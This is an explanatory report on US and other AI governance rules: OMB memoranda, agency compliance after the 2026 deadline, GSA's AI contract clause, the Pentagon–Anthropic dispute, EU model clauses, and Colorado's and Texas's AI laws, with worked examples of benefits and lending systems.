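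Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them, though the agency must still follow the practices where practicable. People should be able to opt in or out "when possible". OMB gives no figure for scale or duration. A pilot that covers one city for three months would clearly qualify, but one that covers a whole state for two years is debatable.

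A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 allows broader waivers than OMB does. The department's Chief AI Officer may waive any requirement, even bans on certain uses, such as improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring" of individuals, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer can lift a ban without an independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date.

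A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's rules on reporting and annual certification should still apply to the minimum practices. The bans, however, are DHS's own, and M-25-21 contains nothing like them, so OMB's waiver procedure offers little protection if the Chief AI Officer lifts one. This matters in practice because Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which is part of DHS, awarded a $125 million contract in September for services that would make it possible to monitor a million people. The agency said it would check any AI in that work against the directive.

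### What agencies did by the deadline

US federal agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in the 2024 inventory (Friedler and Selbst) and more than 3,000 for 2025 (Nextgov, cited by Froude). These totals include uses ranging from office chatbots to face recognition. The number of high-impact uses is less informative than it should be because each agency decides which of its uses count as high-impact.

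After the April deadline, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results:

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
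| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, with monitoring and independent review unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
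| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| GSA | Published an inventory without risk levels |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory and did not respond |

A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact AI use had the proper safeguards, but NASA recorded in its inventory that it was still developing the monitoring procedures and had not completed the independent review. That review is part of the impact assessment, which must be complete before deployment, and the official who accepts the risk needs the reviewer's comments before signing. If the system was already in use, NASA should have stopped it or published a waiver. Outsiders could spot the problem only because OMB's rules had produced a public inventory entry with a separate line for the review.

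Reclassification is harder to judge from outside. One of the Energy Department's two uses was Microsoft's Copilot assistant for office software at a national laboratory. An assistant that drafts emails is unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, so the original label may have been wrong. But reclassifying a system also removes the duty to test it, so an agency about to miss a deadline has a reason to reclassify.

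Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Los Alamos laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Chief AI Officer had waived the tool's independent review, even though the department had classified it as not high-impact and so needed no waiver. The low number of waivers is not very reassuring, since an agency can reclassify a system or call it a pilot instead of issuing a waiver, which it would have to report to OMB.

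The public knew least about some of the most consequential systems. Officers use Mobile Fortify, an app that DHS lists as high-impact, to photograph someone and compare the face with a database. DHS had posted no update on the app after the deadline. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but it had also had a year's notice. Someone the app misidentifies in the street may not learn that a match caused the stop, and could hardly appeal it.

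### Checks by auditors and researchers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in February that DHS's January 2026 inventory contained the required information. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reported that the entries had little detail on how well immigration enforcement tools performed. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards of transparency. The two findings are compatible because GAO checked whether the required fields contained information, and a department can fill in every field without giving an outsider enough to judge the risk.

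The Small Business Administration (SBA) had listed no high-impact uses in its public AI inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a September report in which the agency's inspector general said it needed an AI governance board and better ways to classify high-impact uses. OMB had required large agencies, including the SBA, to convene such boards by early July 2025. An inventory with no high-impact uses may therefore mean that an agency has none or that it has not checked properly.

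Staffing may be the most serious problem. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an information technology official at the Department of Agriculture considers keeping a human in the loop no longer sustainable after staff cuts. This is one official's opinion, but it conflicts with OPM's decision to exempt AI used in hiring from the minimum practices, which assumes that an official will carefully review the AI's work. If agencies lack the staff for that review, more of their systems are high-impact than they admit.

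### Whether principles need an intermediate instrument

Friedler and Selbst argue that memoranda like OMB's are necessary "intermediate instruments". A principle such as "AI should be safe" is too vague for an agency to act on, but OMB could not write separate rules for thousands of systems with uses as different as detecting invasive bullfrogs and estimating veterans' risk of suicide. It needed rules specific enough to follow and check, but general enough to fit all of them. Because OMB has few experts in medicine or policing, the rules mostly concern procedure, and agencies decide what counts as good performance. Friedler and Selbst think the need for such rules helps explain why so much of M-24-10 survived a change of president.

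Some evidence supports this. Langevin cites a 2023 study, conducted before either memorandum, that found nearly half of federal agencies had not published their required inventories and could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the actions required by the main federal AI rules. By April 2026, the VA had documented nine items for each of 90 systems, and the Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Such results would be hard to get from principles alone. The comparison is rough, though, because by then agencies also had more experience with AI and Congress was paying more attention.

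The same record shows that an intermediate instrument is not enough, which Friedler and Selbst do not claim. Missing a deadline had few visible consequences. OMB can review an agency's compliance, but the agency decides which uses are high-impact, appoints the reviewer, accepts the risk and grants the waivers. Of the five elements of accountability described earlier, the memorandum supplies actors, standards and a process for explanation, but its forum and consequences are weak.

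Canada's government uses a different instrument, which Friedler and Selbst describe without ranking it against OMB's. Officials answer a questionnaire about a system's stakes, context and abilities, and the answers produce a risk score. Systems with higher scores face stricter requirements and need approval from someone more senior. An assistant deputy minister can approve systems in the two lowest tiers, but the head of the department must approve those in the third, and the Treasury Board, roughly Canada's equivalent of OMB, must approve those in the fourth. Departments publish their completed assessments.

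This would address the main weakness in the American system, because someone outside the department has to approve the riskiest uses, and anyone can read the answers behind a score. But departments complete the questionnaire themselves, and promised safeguards lower the score, so an official can avoid a higher tier by describing a system favourably. Still, a published answer is easier to challenge than an unpublished judgement about what counts as "a principal basis". OMB could borrow the Canadian approval rule for a short list of uses, such as face recognition by police, without examining thousands of systems.

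### Australia's two sets of rules

Australia separates guidance for business from duties for government more visibly than the United States does. Companies received a voluntary standard with ten "guardrails" in September 2024, and the National AI Centre published the shorter *Guidance for AI Adoption*, also voluntary, in October 2025. The first of its six practices is to decide who is accountable and the last is to maintain human control, but no AI law requires companies to do either.

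Most Australian federal agencies must follow the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, which took effect in September 2024. It gave them 90 days to designate accountable officials and six months to publish a statement about how they use AI. The defence portfolio and the national intelligence community are exempt. US intelligence agencies are similarly exempt from OMB's main safeguards.

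An Australian accountable official is responsible for carrying out the policy across the agency. Under the original rules, the official was not automatically responsible for any particular AI system, so an agency could name its official on time and still have nobody accountable for a faulty benefits tool. A second version of the policy, in force since December 2025, addresses this by requiring an accountable owner for each use within its scope and an internal register of those uses. The owner resembles the American official who signs the impact assessment, though OMB asks for that signature only on high-impact systems.

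## Government contracts for AI

OMB can order a federal agency to test an AI system but cannot require the system's maker to cooperate, so the agency has to secure that cooperation by contract. Govern 6 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework suggests policies for suppliers but leaves the contract terms to the buyer.

### How a policy becomes a supplier's duty

Suppose the benefits office described earlier buys its recommendation system from a software company. The office's policy is to use no system that gets more than 5 per cent of recommendations wrong, and to have a caseworker review every recommended denial. The company has never agreed to either rule.

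The office first publishes a tender, or public invitation to bid, for a system with an error rate below 5 per cent on the office's own past applications, a screen that shows the evidence behind each denial, and a way for caseworkers to overrule it. Bidders respond with documents and test results, and the office runs its own test on the best offers. The office then writes the winning bidder's promises into the contract, along with the method for measuring errors. A sales claim left out of the contract may be hard to enforce.

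The software company probably rents its underlying model from an AI developer and runs it on a cloud company's servers. The office has no contract with either company. A flow-down clause requires the software company to include the office's terms in its contracts with both. If it fails to, the office can usually act only against the software company.

Once the system is running, the office repeats its tests and reads the supplier's reports. The contract also needs a remedy for bad results, such as a deadline for repairs, a return to the previous version, suspension or termination. Each step relies on the earlier ones, so the office will struggle to end the contract over an 8 per cent error rate if the contract never set a limit on errors.

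### What only the supplier knows

The office can measure the average error rate itself, but it cannot easily find out why errors happen or when the system has changed. Its caseworkers need to know both to review denials well.

| What the supplier knows | Why the office needs it |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model is running | The director approved only the version that quality control tested |
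| Test results for different kinds of case | Caseworkers can look harder where the system tends to fail |
| Hidden instructions and filters | An instruction to deny incomplete applications could look like a judgement about the applicant |
| Records the system retrieved | A caseworker can see whether it used the right wage file |
| Changes a reseller made | The developer's test results may no longer apply |
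| Faults other customers reported | The office may have the same fault |

Suppliers have some good reasons for secrecy. Competitors could copy a disclosed design, and people could use a published list of filters to evade them. But a company could disclose most of the facts in the table without revealing its model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which a caseworker couldn't use anyway.

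### M-25-22 on buying AI

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) came out the same day as M-25-21. It covers contracts from tenders issued since 30 September 2025, and older contracts when an agency extends them. It exempts the intelligence agencies, national security systems, and common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

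An agency has to consider early whether a purchase is likely to involve high-impact AI and, when practicable, tell bidders. For those uses, it should ask for enough information to complete the impact assessment that M-25-21 requires. A supplier that learns only after winning the contract that the agency needs this information could refuse to provide it or charge extra for it.

The rules on testing are the strongest part. Agencies must test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable", and contracts must let them keep testing afterwards, for example every quarter. An agency that runs its own evaluation must use data that it defined itself and that closely resembles real cases. The supplier should not have access to this data. The supplier may test the product instead if the agency monitors the testing closely and gets results detailed enough for someone else to verify, where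 practicable.

Under OMB's rules, a contract cannot stop an agency from disclosing the supplier's test results internally. The rules do not protect publication in the same way, so applicants may never see the results.

M-25-22 is weaker on updates. OMB encourages agencies to make suppliers meet performance standards before releasing a new version, and tells agencies to "consider" requiring notice of new features, but it mandates neither. If the benefits system got worse the day after a quarterly test, it could process about 30,000 applications before the next test.

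OMB requires contracts to ensure compliance with M-25-21's minimum practices for human oversight. It does not specify what a supplier must build to make compliance possible, such as an override or a display of the evidence. It also does not set a deadline for suppliers to report malfunctions.

### M-26-04 on "unbiased AI"

President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, added requirements for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. LLMs that the government buys must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) directs agencies to write both principles into new LLM contracts. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them.

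Every tender for an LLM must ask for four things:

- the developer's policy on acceptable uses
- a summary "card" for the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency may ask for more, including the hidden instructions, the filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes a reseller has made to the model. This information would tell the benefits office several things it doesn't know. But many agencies buy through resellers, and OMB acknowledges that a reseller can pass on only what the developer is willing to share.

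Hickok (2026), in *Lawfare*, criticises M-26-04 for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The criticism of self-evaluation is fair for neutrality, since OMB asks for the supplier's own results and describes no independent test. Agencies can still use the testing rights in M-25-22 to check accuracy. Neutrality is also harder to test than accuracy because people disagree about which answers are neutral.

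OMB tells agencies to make the relevant terms "material" to eligibility and payment, so they can terminate the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. Termination is a real sanction, but M-26-04 covers a narrow set of faults. A system could be truthful and politically neutral and still overlook a document that entitles someone to benefits. OMB says agencies that follow its memoranda will ensure that people are accountable for decisions involving LLMs, but M-26-04 adds no rule on who reviews an output and no deadline for reporting incidents. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

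### The General Services Administration's clause

The two memoranda tell agencies what their contracts should achieve. GSA, the government's purchasing agency, wrote the contract language itself. It published a first draft in March 2026 and a second in June, and issued the final clause on 28 September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA used a "class deviation" from its own purchasing regulations, which let the clause take effect on 19 October without formal rulemaking. It stays in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation.

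The versions differ considerably:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | All AI systems | LLMs, unless incidental or part of a common commercial product | LLMs the government buys, including document tools where the LLM is a material feature |
| Other companies in the chain | The main contractor answers for them | Terms flow down to four defined roles | Terms flow down to subcontractors that handle government data |
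| Notice of a breach of the clause | No set deadline | 72 hours after any known breach | 72 hours after a material breach |
| Notice of a change that makes outputs worse | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Supplier's liability for the cost of removing a system | Reasonable costs | A cap, with the figure left blank | At most 25 per cent of the affected order |

NIST's voluntary framework helped determine who would be bound by GSA's AI contract clause. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that GSA based the four roles in its June draft on the framework's appendix of people and organisations involved in AI. GSA later deleted the roles, but according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause flows down to subcontractors that do AI design, development, deployment, or operation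 and monitoring. These are still NIST's categories, so a company that has never adopted the framework can now owe duties because its work fits one of them.

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) had the most detailed term on human oversight, which required the contractor to "provide a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". If a system worked in several steps, it had to summarise them and show which model it had used and why. The system also had to link to its sources and quote the relevant passages. A caseworker could use those links to check a denial against the original wage record. The summary of steps is less reliable, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong.

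According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), the June draft kept a requirement for oversight and traceability tools, and Will does not list this requirement among the terms that GSA removed from the final clause. Even in the March draft, the requirement gave the agency tools but left the agency to decide which outputs a person should review and when.

The March draft also required documents consistent with the NIST framework, a list of known biases and limitations, and anything else the agency needed for its impact assessment. These materials would have supplied much of what M-25-22 describes only in general terms.

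The March draft's 72-hour rule covered information security incidents, such as a leak of applicants' records. A rise in wrongful denials would normally come under the seven-day rule. In seven days the benefits system recommends about 700 denials. If an update raised the share that were wrong from 8 to 16 per cent, the system would make 56 extra wrongful recommendations before the supplier had to tell the office. In the drafts, the seven days began only when the supplier identified the change, so a supplier that monitored its system poorly might never have to report anything.

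Privacy rules can make that monitoring harder. The June draft required "eyes off" handling, with technical controls to stop the supplier's staff from reading government data. This protects applicants, but the supplier cannot check denials for mistakes, so only the agency can review them. GSA's final clause allows support and maintenance providers to access the data where they need it to perform the contract.

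Under the final clause, the government can suspend an LLM at any time and run automated tests on it for bias, truthfulness and safety. The March and June drafts let the government keep its test questions secret. GSA also removed most of the language on ideological neutrality. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. M-26-04 still applies to agencies, so they may have to add their own neutrality terms.

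### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The March draft also provided that an AI system "must not refuse" a government request because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. The June draft kept this term, though neither draft required a supplier to retrain its model. M-26-04 requires agencies to ask for a supplier's acceptable use policy, but this term would have barred the supplier from relying on that policy to refuse a request.

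GSA published the March draft just after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had been supplying Claude to the Pentagon and insisted that the Pentagon not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's involvement. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and gave Anthropic a deadline in late February, but Anthropic refused.

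Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person involved. On surveillance, he was concerned that the government can legally buy scattered data about people's movements and browsing, and that AI could combine it into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, which a promise to obey the law would not prevent.

Pentagon officials replied that they had no intention of doing either, that laws and military policies already set the limits, and that a private company should not have a veto over lawful operations. A commander who relies on a system does need to know that its supplier will not withdraw it mid-mission. The government, unlike Anthropic, also answers to Congress and voters for its use of force.

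The Pentagon's position is weaker where the limit is only a policy. The Pentagon wrote its directive on autonomous weapons and can revise it, whereas changing a contract term would have required Anthropic's consent. If the Pentagon had no plans to exceed either limit, accepting both in the contract would have constrained it little in the short run, though it would have set a precedent for other suppliers.

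On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to replace them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on military systems. The designation also put Anthropic's business with other defence contractors at risk. The same day, its competitor OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits while permitting all lawful uses.

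Anthropic sued in March, and on the 26th Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation, made under a different law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

The lawsuits concerned the punishment, and nobody disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. That power alone puts heavy pressure on a supplier to relax its conditions. The Pentagon used its purchasing power to try to remove a supplier's requirement that a person stay involved, whereas the buyers in most of the contracts described here use theirs to obtain human oversight.

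### European model clauses

Public buyers in the EU can use model contract clauses for AI, which a network of procurement specialists developed with the European Commission's support and updated in 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They are voluntary, and a buyer attaches them to a main contract that covers matters such as price and liability.

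The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to design the system so that it can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". This wording comes from Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as do the powers to overrule and stop the system. GSA's March draft was more specific about what a reviewer should see on the screen, such as links to sources. Buyers would benefit from combining the two, because a caseworker who can overrule a system still needs evidence to decide when to do so.

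The European clauses are particularly useful while the Act's high-risk duties are on hold. A city that includes them in a contract signed in 2026 can demand oversight features immediately, more than a year before Article 14 applies to most high-risk systems. People affected by the AI systems benefit less because they are not parties to the contract and generally cannot enforce it.

### Small buyers and standard terms

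Even the US government had to compromise with its suppliers. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the June draft of the clause. The software trade group BSA warned that companies that only provide services based on commercial LLMs would probably be unable to comply. GSA then applied the clause to subcontractors only if they handle government data, and capped the cost of removing a system.

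Some of these objections were sound. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called flow-down unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such a developer may not know that a contractor is using its model, and the two have no contract to add a clause to. The main contractor can still test the model and take responsibility for the results.

A small town has much less bargaining power than the federal government. It may have to accept a supplier's standard terms, which might let the supplier change the model without notice and exclude liability for errors. GSA's clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts with a click, according to Wiley Rein. A town acting alone could hardly get a large AI company to agree to such a clause.

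A town could buy jointly with other towns or through a larger government's contract. It could also ask for the documents that M-26-04 requires federal suppliers to provide, since a company that has already written them can easily share them. If the supplier still won't give notice of updates, the town can avoid using the product for high-risk decisions.

### Clauses that nobody checks

A strong clause achieves little if nobody checks whether the supplier follows it. Under GSA's final clause, a main contractor can use signed statements from subcontractors as part of its proof of compliance. These are easy to collect, but a subcontractor may sign one without testing anything. The government has the right to run its own tests, which would reveal more, but GSA does not require agencies to do so.

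Will (2026) found in *‘Hallelujah’* that some commenters on the drafts were relieved by the final clause but still worried about how it would work in practice. Staffing is one reason for concern, because an agency without enough people to review AI outputs is unlikely to have many to spare for retesting a supplier's model every quarter.

Enforcement can also be expensive and disruptive for the buyer, which gives managers good reasons to overlook a breach. Suppose the benefits office has a $2 million order under GSA's clause and terminates it because the supplier broke the terms. If removing the system costs $800,000, the supplier owes at most $500,000 of that and the office pays the rest. The office must also send all its applications back to caseworkers until it has a replacement.

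Smaller remedies are easier to use because they don't force the office to switch the system off. For example, the office could withhold part of each quarterly payment until the system passes a test on cases the supplier has not seen. It could also name one employee who must run the test and sign the result.

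## State laws in Colorado and Texas

A state law can reach companies that government contracts don't, such as a lender or a landlord that sells nothing to the government. Colorado and Texas both passed laws that gave companies a legal advantage for following NIST's guidance, without requiring anyone to follow it. Colorado's legislature repealed its version in May 2026, before it took effect. The Texas version has been in force since 1 January 2026, but few companies are likely to need it.

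### How a law can reward a voluntary framework

A safe harbour of this kind changes what each side has to prove in court. Suppose the law requires restaurants to take reasonable care, meaning the caution a sensible restaurant would take in the same situation, and a customer falls ill after a meal. Ordinarily, the accuser has to prove that the restaurant did not take reasonable care.

A rebuttable presumption makes the accuser's case harder to prove. If the restaurant shows that it kept the fridge records described in a voluntary hygiene code, the court assumes that it took reasonable care. The accuser can still win by proving that it did not, perhaps with evidence that the cook made up the temperatures.

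An affirmative defence lets a restaurant that broke the law avoid liability if it proves certain further facts, for example that it discovered the undercooked chicken itself and fixed the problem. The restaurant has the burden of proving these facts, so it loses if the evidence on them is evenly balanced.

### Colorado's 2024 AI Act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact between groups, even unintended ones.

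A deployer had to run a risk management programme that set out the principles, processes and staff it used to find and reduce discrimination. The programme had to be reasonable in light of the latest version of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognised framework at least as strict as the act. What was reasonable also depended on the company's size, its AI systems and the sensitivity of its data, so a small lender could do less than a national one.

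The deployer also had to check each system for discrimination and assess its impact every year, and assess the impact again within 90 days of a substantial modification. It had to explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. A deployer that met all its duties would have gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.

A company could use the affirmative defence if it discovered a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, cured it, and proved that it otherwise complied with a framework. For the programme, the act referred to NIST "or" ISO/IEC 42001, but for the defence it required NIST "and" ISO/IEC 42001, unless the company used an equally strict alternative or one that the attorney general had designated. A lender that followed only NIST could therefore have had an acceptable programme but not qualified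 for the defence.

Both protections applied only when the attorney general sued. People could not sue under the act, but they could still sue under other discrimination laws, where the company could use neither protection.

### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Technology companies objected to its cost, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, according to StateScoop. A working group set up by Governor Jared Polis proposed substantial changes in March 2026.

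On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the act, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department joined the case and argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the act would require companies to prevent unintentional differences in impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The exemption covered AI used solely to widen an applicant pool for diversity or to redress historical discrimination.

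A magistrate judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's AI act on 27 April, after the state's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the state could not penalise any violation until 14 days after the court ruled on a request for an injunction. The order did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

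On 14 May, Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the 2024 act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, reinforced by federal pressure and the EU's delay of its own rules. The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit might delay it. However, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the date on 20 November.

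### What survived in Colorado

| | 2024 act (never in force) | 2026 act (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No duty in this act; other discrimination law applies |
| Risk management programme | Judged against NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | None |
| Impact assessment and yearly check for discrimination | Required | None |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Reasons, and how the AI contributed | Plain description of the decision and the AI's role within 30 days |
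| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Correcting a violation | A defence that the company had to prove | 60 days after a notice, where the attorney general thinks a cure is possible |

The framework provisions are gone, as is what DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) calls the "affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination". The human review requirement remains and is better defined. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider relevant primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the system's limits and the main factors behind its output. Michigan's fraud investigators would often have failed to meet these requirements.

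But "commercially reasonable" is a large loophole. Suppose a lender denies 4,600 applications a year and each review takes half an hour. If 5 per cent of applicants ask for a review, the lender needs 115 hours of staff time, which it could hardly call unreasonable. If all of them ask, it needs 2,300 hours, and it might well argue that this is unreasonable and would have a reason to make the right to a review less visible.

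Colorado kept a check on individual decisions but dropped the checks on whole systems, and the second change is the larger loss. The yearly check in the 2024 act could have shown that a system denies women more often than men, a pattern that a review of one woman's file cannot reveal.

The attorney general has to adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says the rules would arrive too close to that date and asks for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger rules at the same stage. Enforcement may be light whichever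 side prevails, because the legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### The Texas act

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* mostly prohibits developing or deploying AI for harmful purposes. Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. The act also bans AI whose sole purpose is to infringe constitutional rights or to produce certain illegal sexual material. Government bodies may not give people social scores that lead to unjustified treatment, and the act limits their use of biometric identification.

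The act does not require private companies to have a risk management programme, name an accountable person, review outputs or hear appeals. Its main disclosure requirement is that government agencies and health care providers tell people they are using AI.

Only the Texas attorney general can sue under the state's act. After receiving a complaint through a public website, the office can demand information about a system's purpose, data, known limits and safeguards. If the attorney general concludes that a company has violated the act, the office gives the company written notice and 60 days to cure the violation. The company must also supply documents showing how it did so and change its policies as needed to prevent a repeat. If it does not, a court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that could have been cured and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that could not.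 A continuing violation carries a further penalty of $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

A company can also avoid liability if it discovers its own violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or someone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the company "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework

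A company needs a framework only if it finds the violation through internal review, not if it finds it by testing. Unlike the defence in Colorado's 2024 act, the wording of this defence also doesn't require the company to cure the violation. Read literally, it would protect a company that discovered a violation and did nothing, though a court might hesitate to accept that.

The act also contains a rebuttable presumption that a company "used reasonable care as required under this chapter". This seems to achieve little, because every prohibition on private companies depends on intent or purpose, and none requires reasonable care.

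### A lender that followed the framework

Suppose a finance company that isn't a bank receives 10,000 loan applications in a year, 6,000 from men and 4,000 from women. It followed the NIST framework by naming an owner for its AI system, testing the system for differences between men and women, and recording who accepted the remaining risk. The supplier then updated the model. Ten months later, an internal review finds that the system approves 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women.

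The updated model gives a lot of weight to gaps in employment, which are more common among the women and hardly predict repayment. Without that factor, the system would have approved 56 per cent of the women, about 440 more than it did. The company removes the factor and reconsiders their applications.

| Law | What the attorney general would have to prove | Evidence the lender would need | Legal weight of the NIST framework |
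|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2024 | The lender did not take reasonable care | For the presumption, proof that it met all its duties as a deployer; for the defence, proof of discovery, cure and compliance with a framework | Considerable |
| Colorado 2026 | The lender failed to give a notice, an explanation or an opportunity for review | Copies of notices and explanations, and records of reviews | None |
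| Texas | The lender intended to discriminate | Usually little; for the defence, proof of how it discovered the violation | Matters only for a violation found by internal review |

Under Colorado's 2024 act, the outcome would probably have depended on the update. If the update was a deliberate change that created a new, foreseeable risk of discrimination, the lender needed another impact assessment within 90 days. With that assessment and its other records, the lender would have had the presumption, and the attorney general would have needed evidence of carelessness, such as an ignored warning from a loan officer. Without the assessment, the lender would have lost the presumption. It could still have tried the affirmative defence, using the dated review and proof of the cure, but it would also have needed to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 or another qualifying framework.

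The different approval rates do not in themselves violate the 2026 act. The women could still sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination law, where complying with the act is no defence. The court would divide fault between the lender and the supplier. The supplier must give notice of material updates within a reasonable time, so it matters whether it told the lender about this one. The act gives no special status to records kept under the NIST framework, but they could serve as ordinary evidence of which version the lender had approved and when it learned of the change.

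In Texas the attorney general would probably lose, because a difference in impact "is not sufficient by itself" to prove intent. The lender would therefore not need the framework defence. It would need it if, for example, an analyst had chosen the factor in order to exclude women and the internal review had exposed this. If the lender had found the problem and kept the factor, the attorney general could use that as evidence of intent.

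Texas treats a federally insured bank as complying with its ban on discrimination if the bank complies with all banking laws. The exemption for banks in Colorado's 2024 act would be harder to meet, because it applied only if their regulators imposed AI rules at least as strict as the act's, including regular audits for discrimination.

### Which version counts

Colorado's 2024 act refers to the "latest version" of NIST's framework, and Texas law refers to the "most recent version". This wording keeps the law current without a new vote, but companies must work out what they have to follow and from when. A law that named version 1.0 would be predictable, but it would keep rewarding companies for following that version after NIST had found something better.

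A company that switched now to NIST's December 2026 draft of version 2.0 could find that the final text is different, and a court would probably wait for the final version. The draft is titled the SI Risk Management Framework, while Colorado's 2024 act referred to the "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework" by name. Had the act survived, lawyers could have argued over whether the renamed document was the latest version of the old one.

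The Texas act names only the Generative AI Profile, which NIST wrote in 2024 to accompany version 1.0 of its framework. If NIST finalises version 2.0 without updating the profile, the 2024 profile will remain the most recent version, and a company could satisfy the act with guidance based on a superseded framework. The profile is also a poor fit for a lender whose model only scores applications. Both problems are less serious because the act also accepts "another nationally or internationally recognized" framework, and the main NIST framework would presumably qualify.

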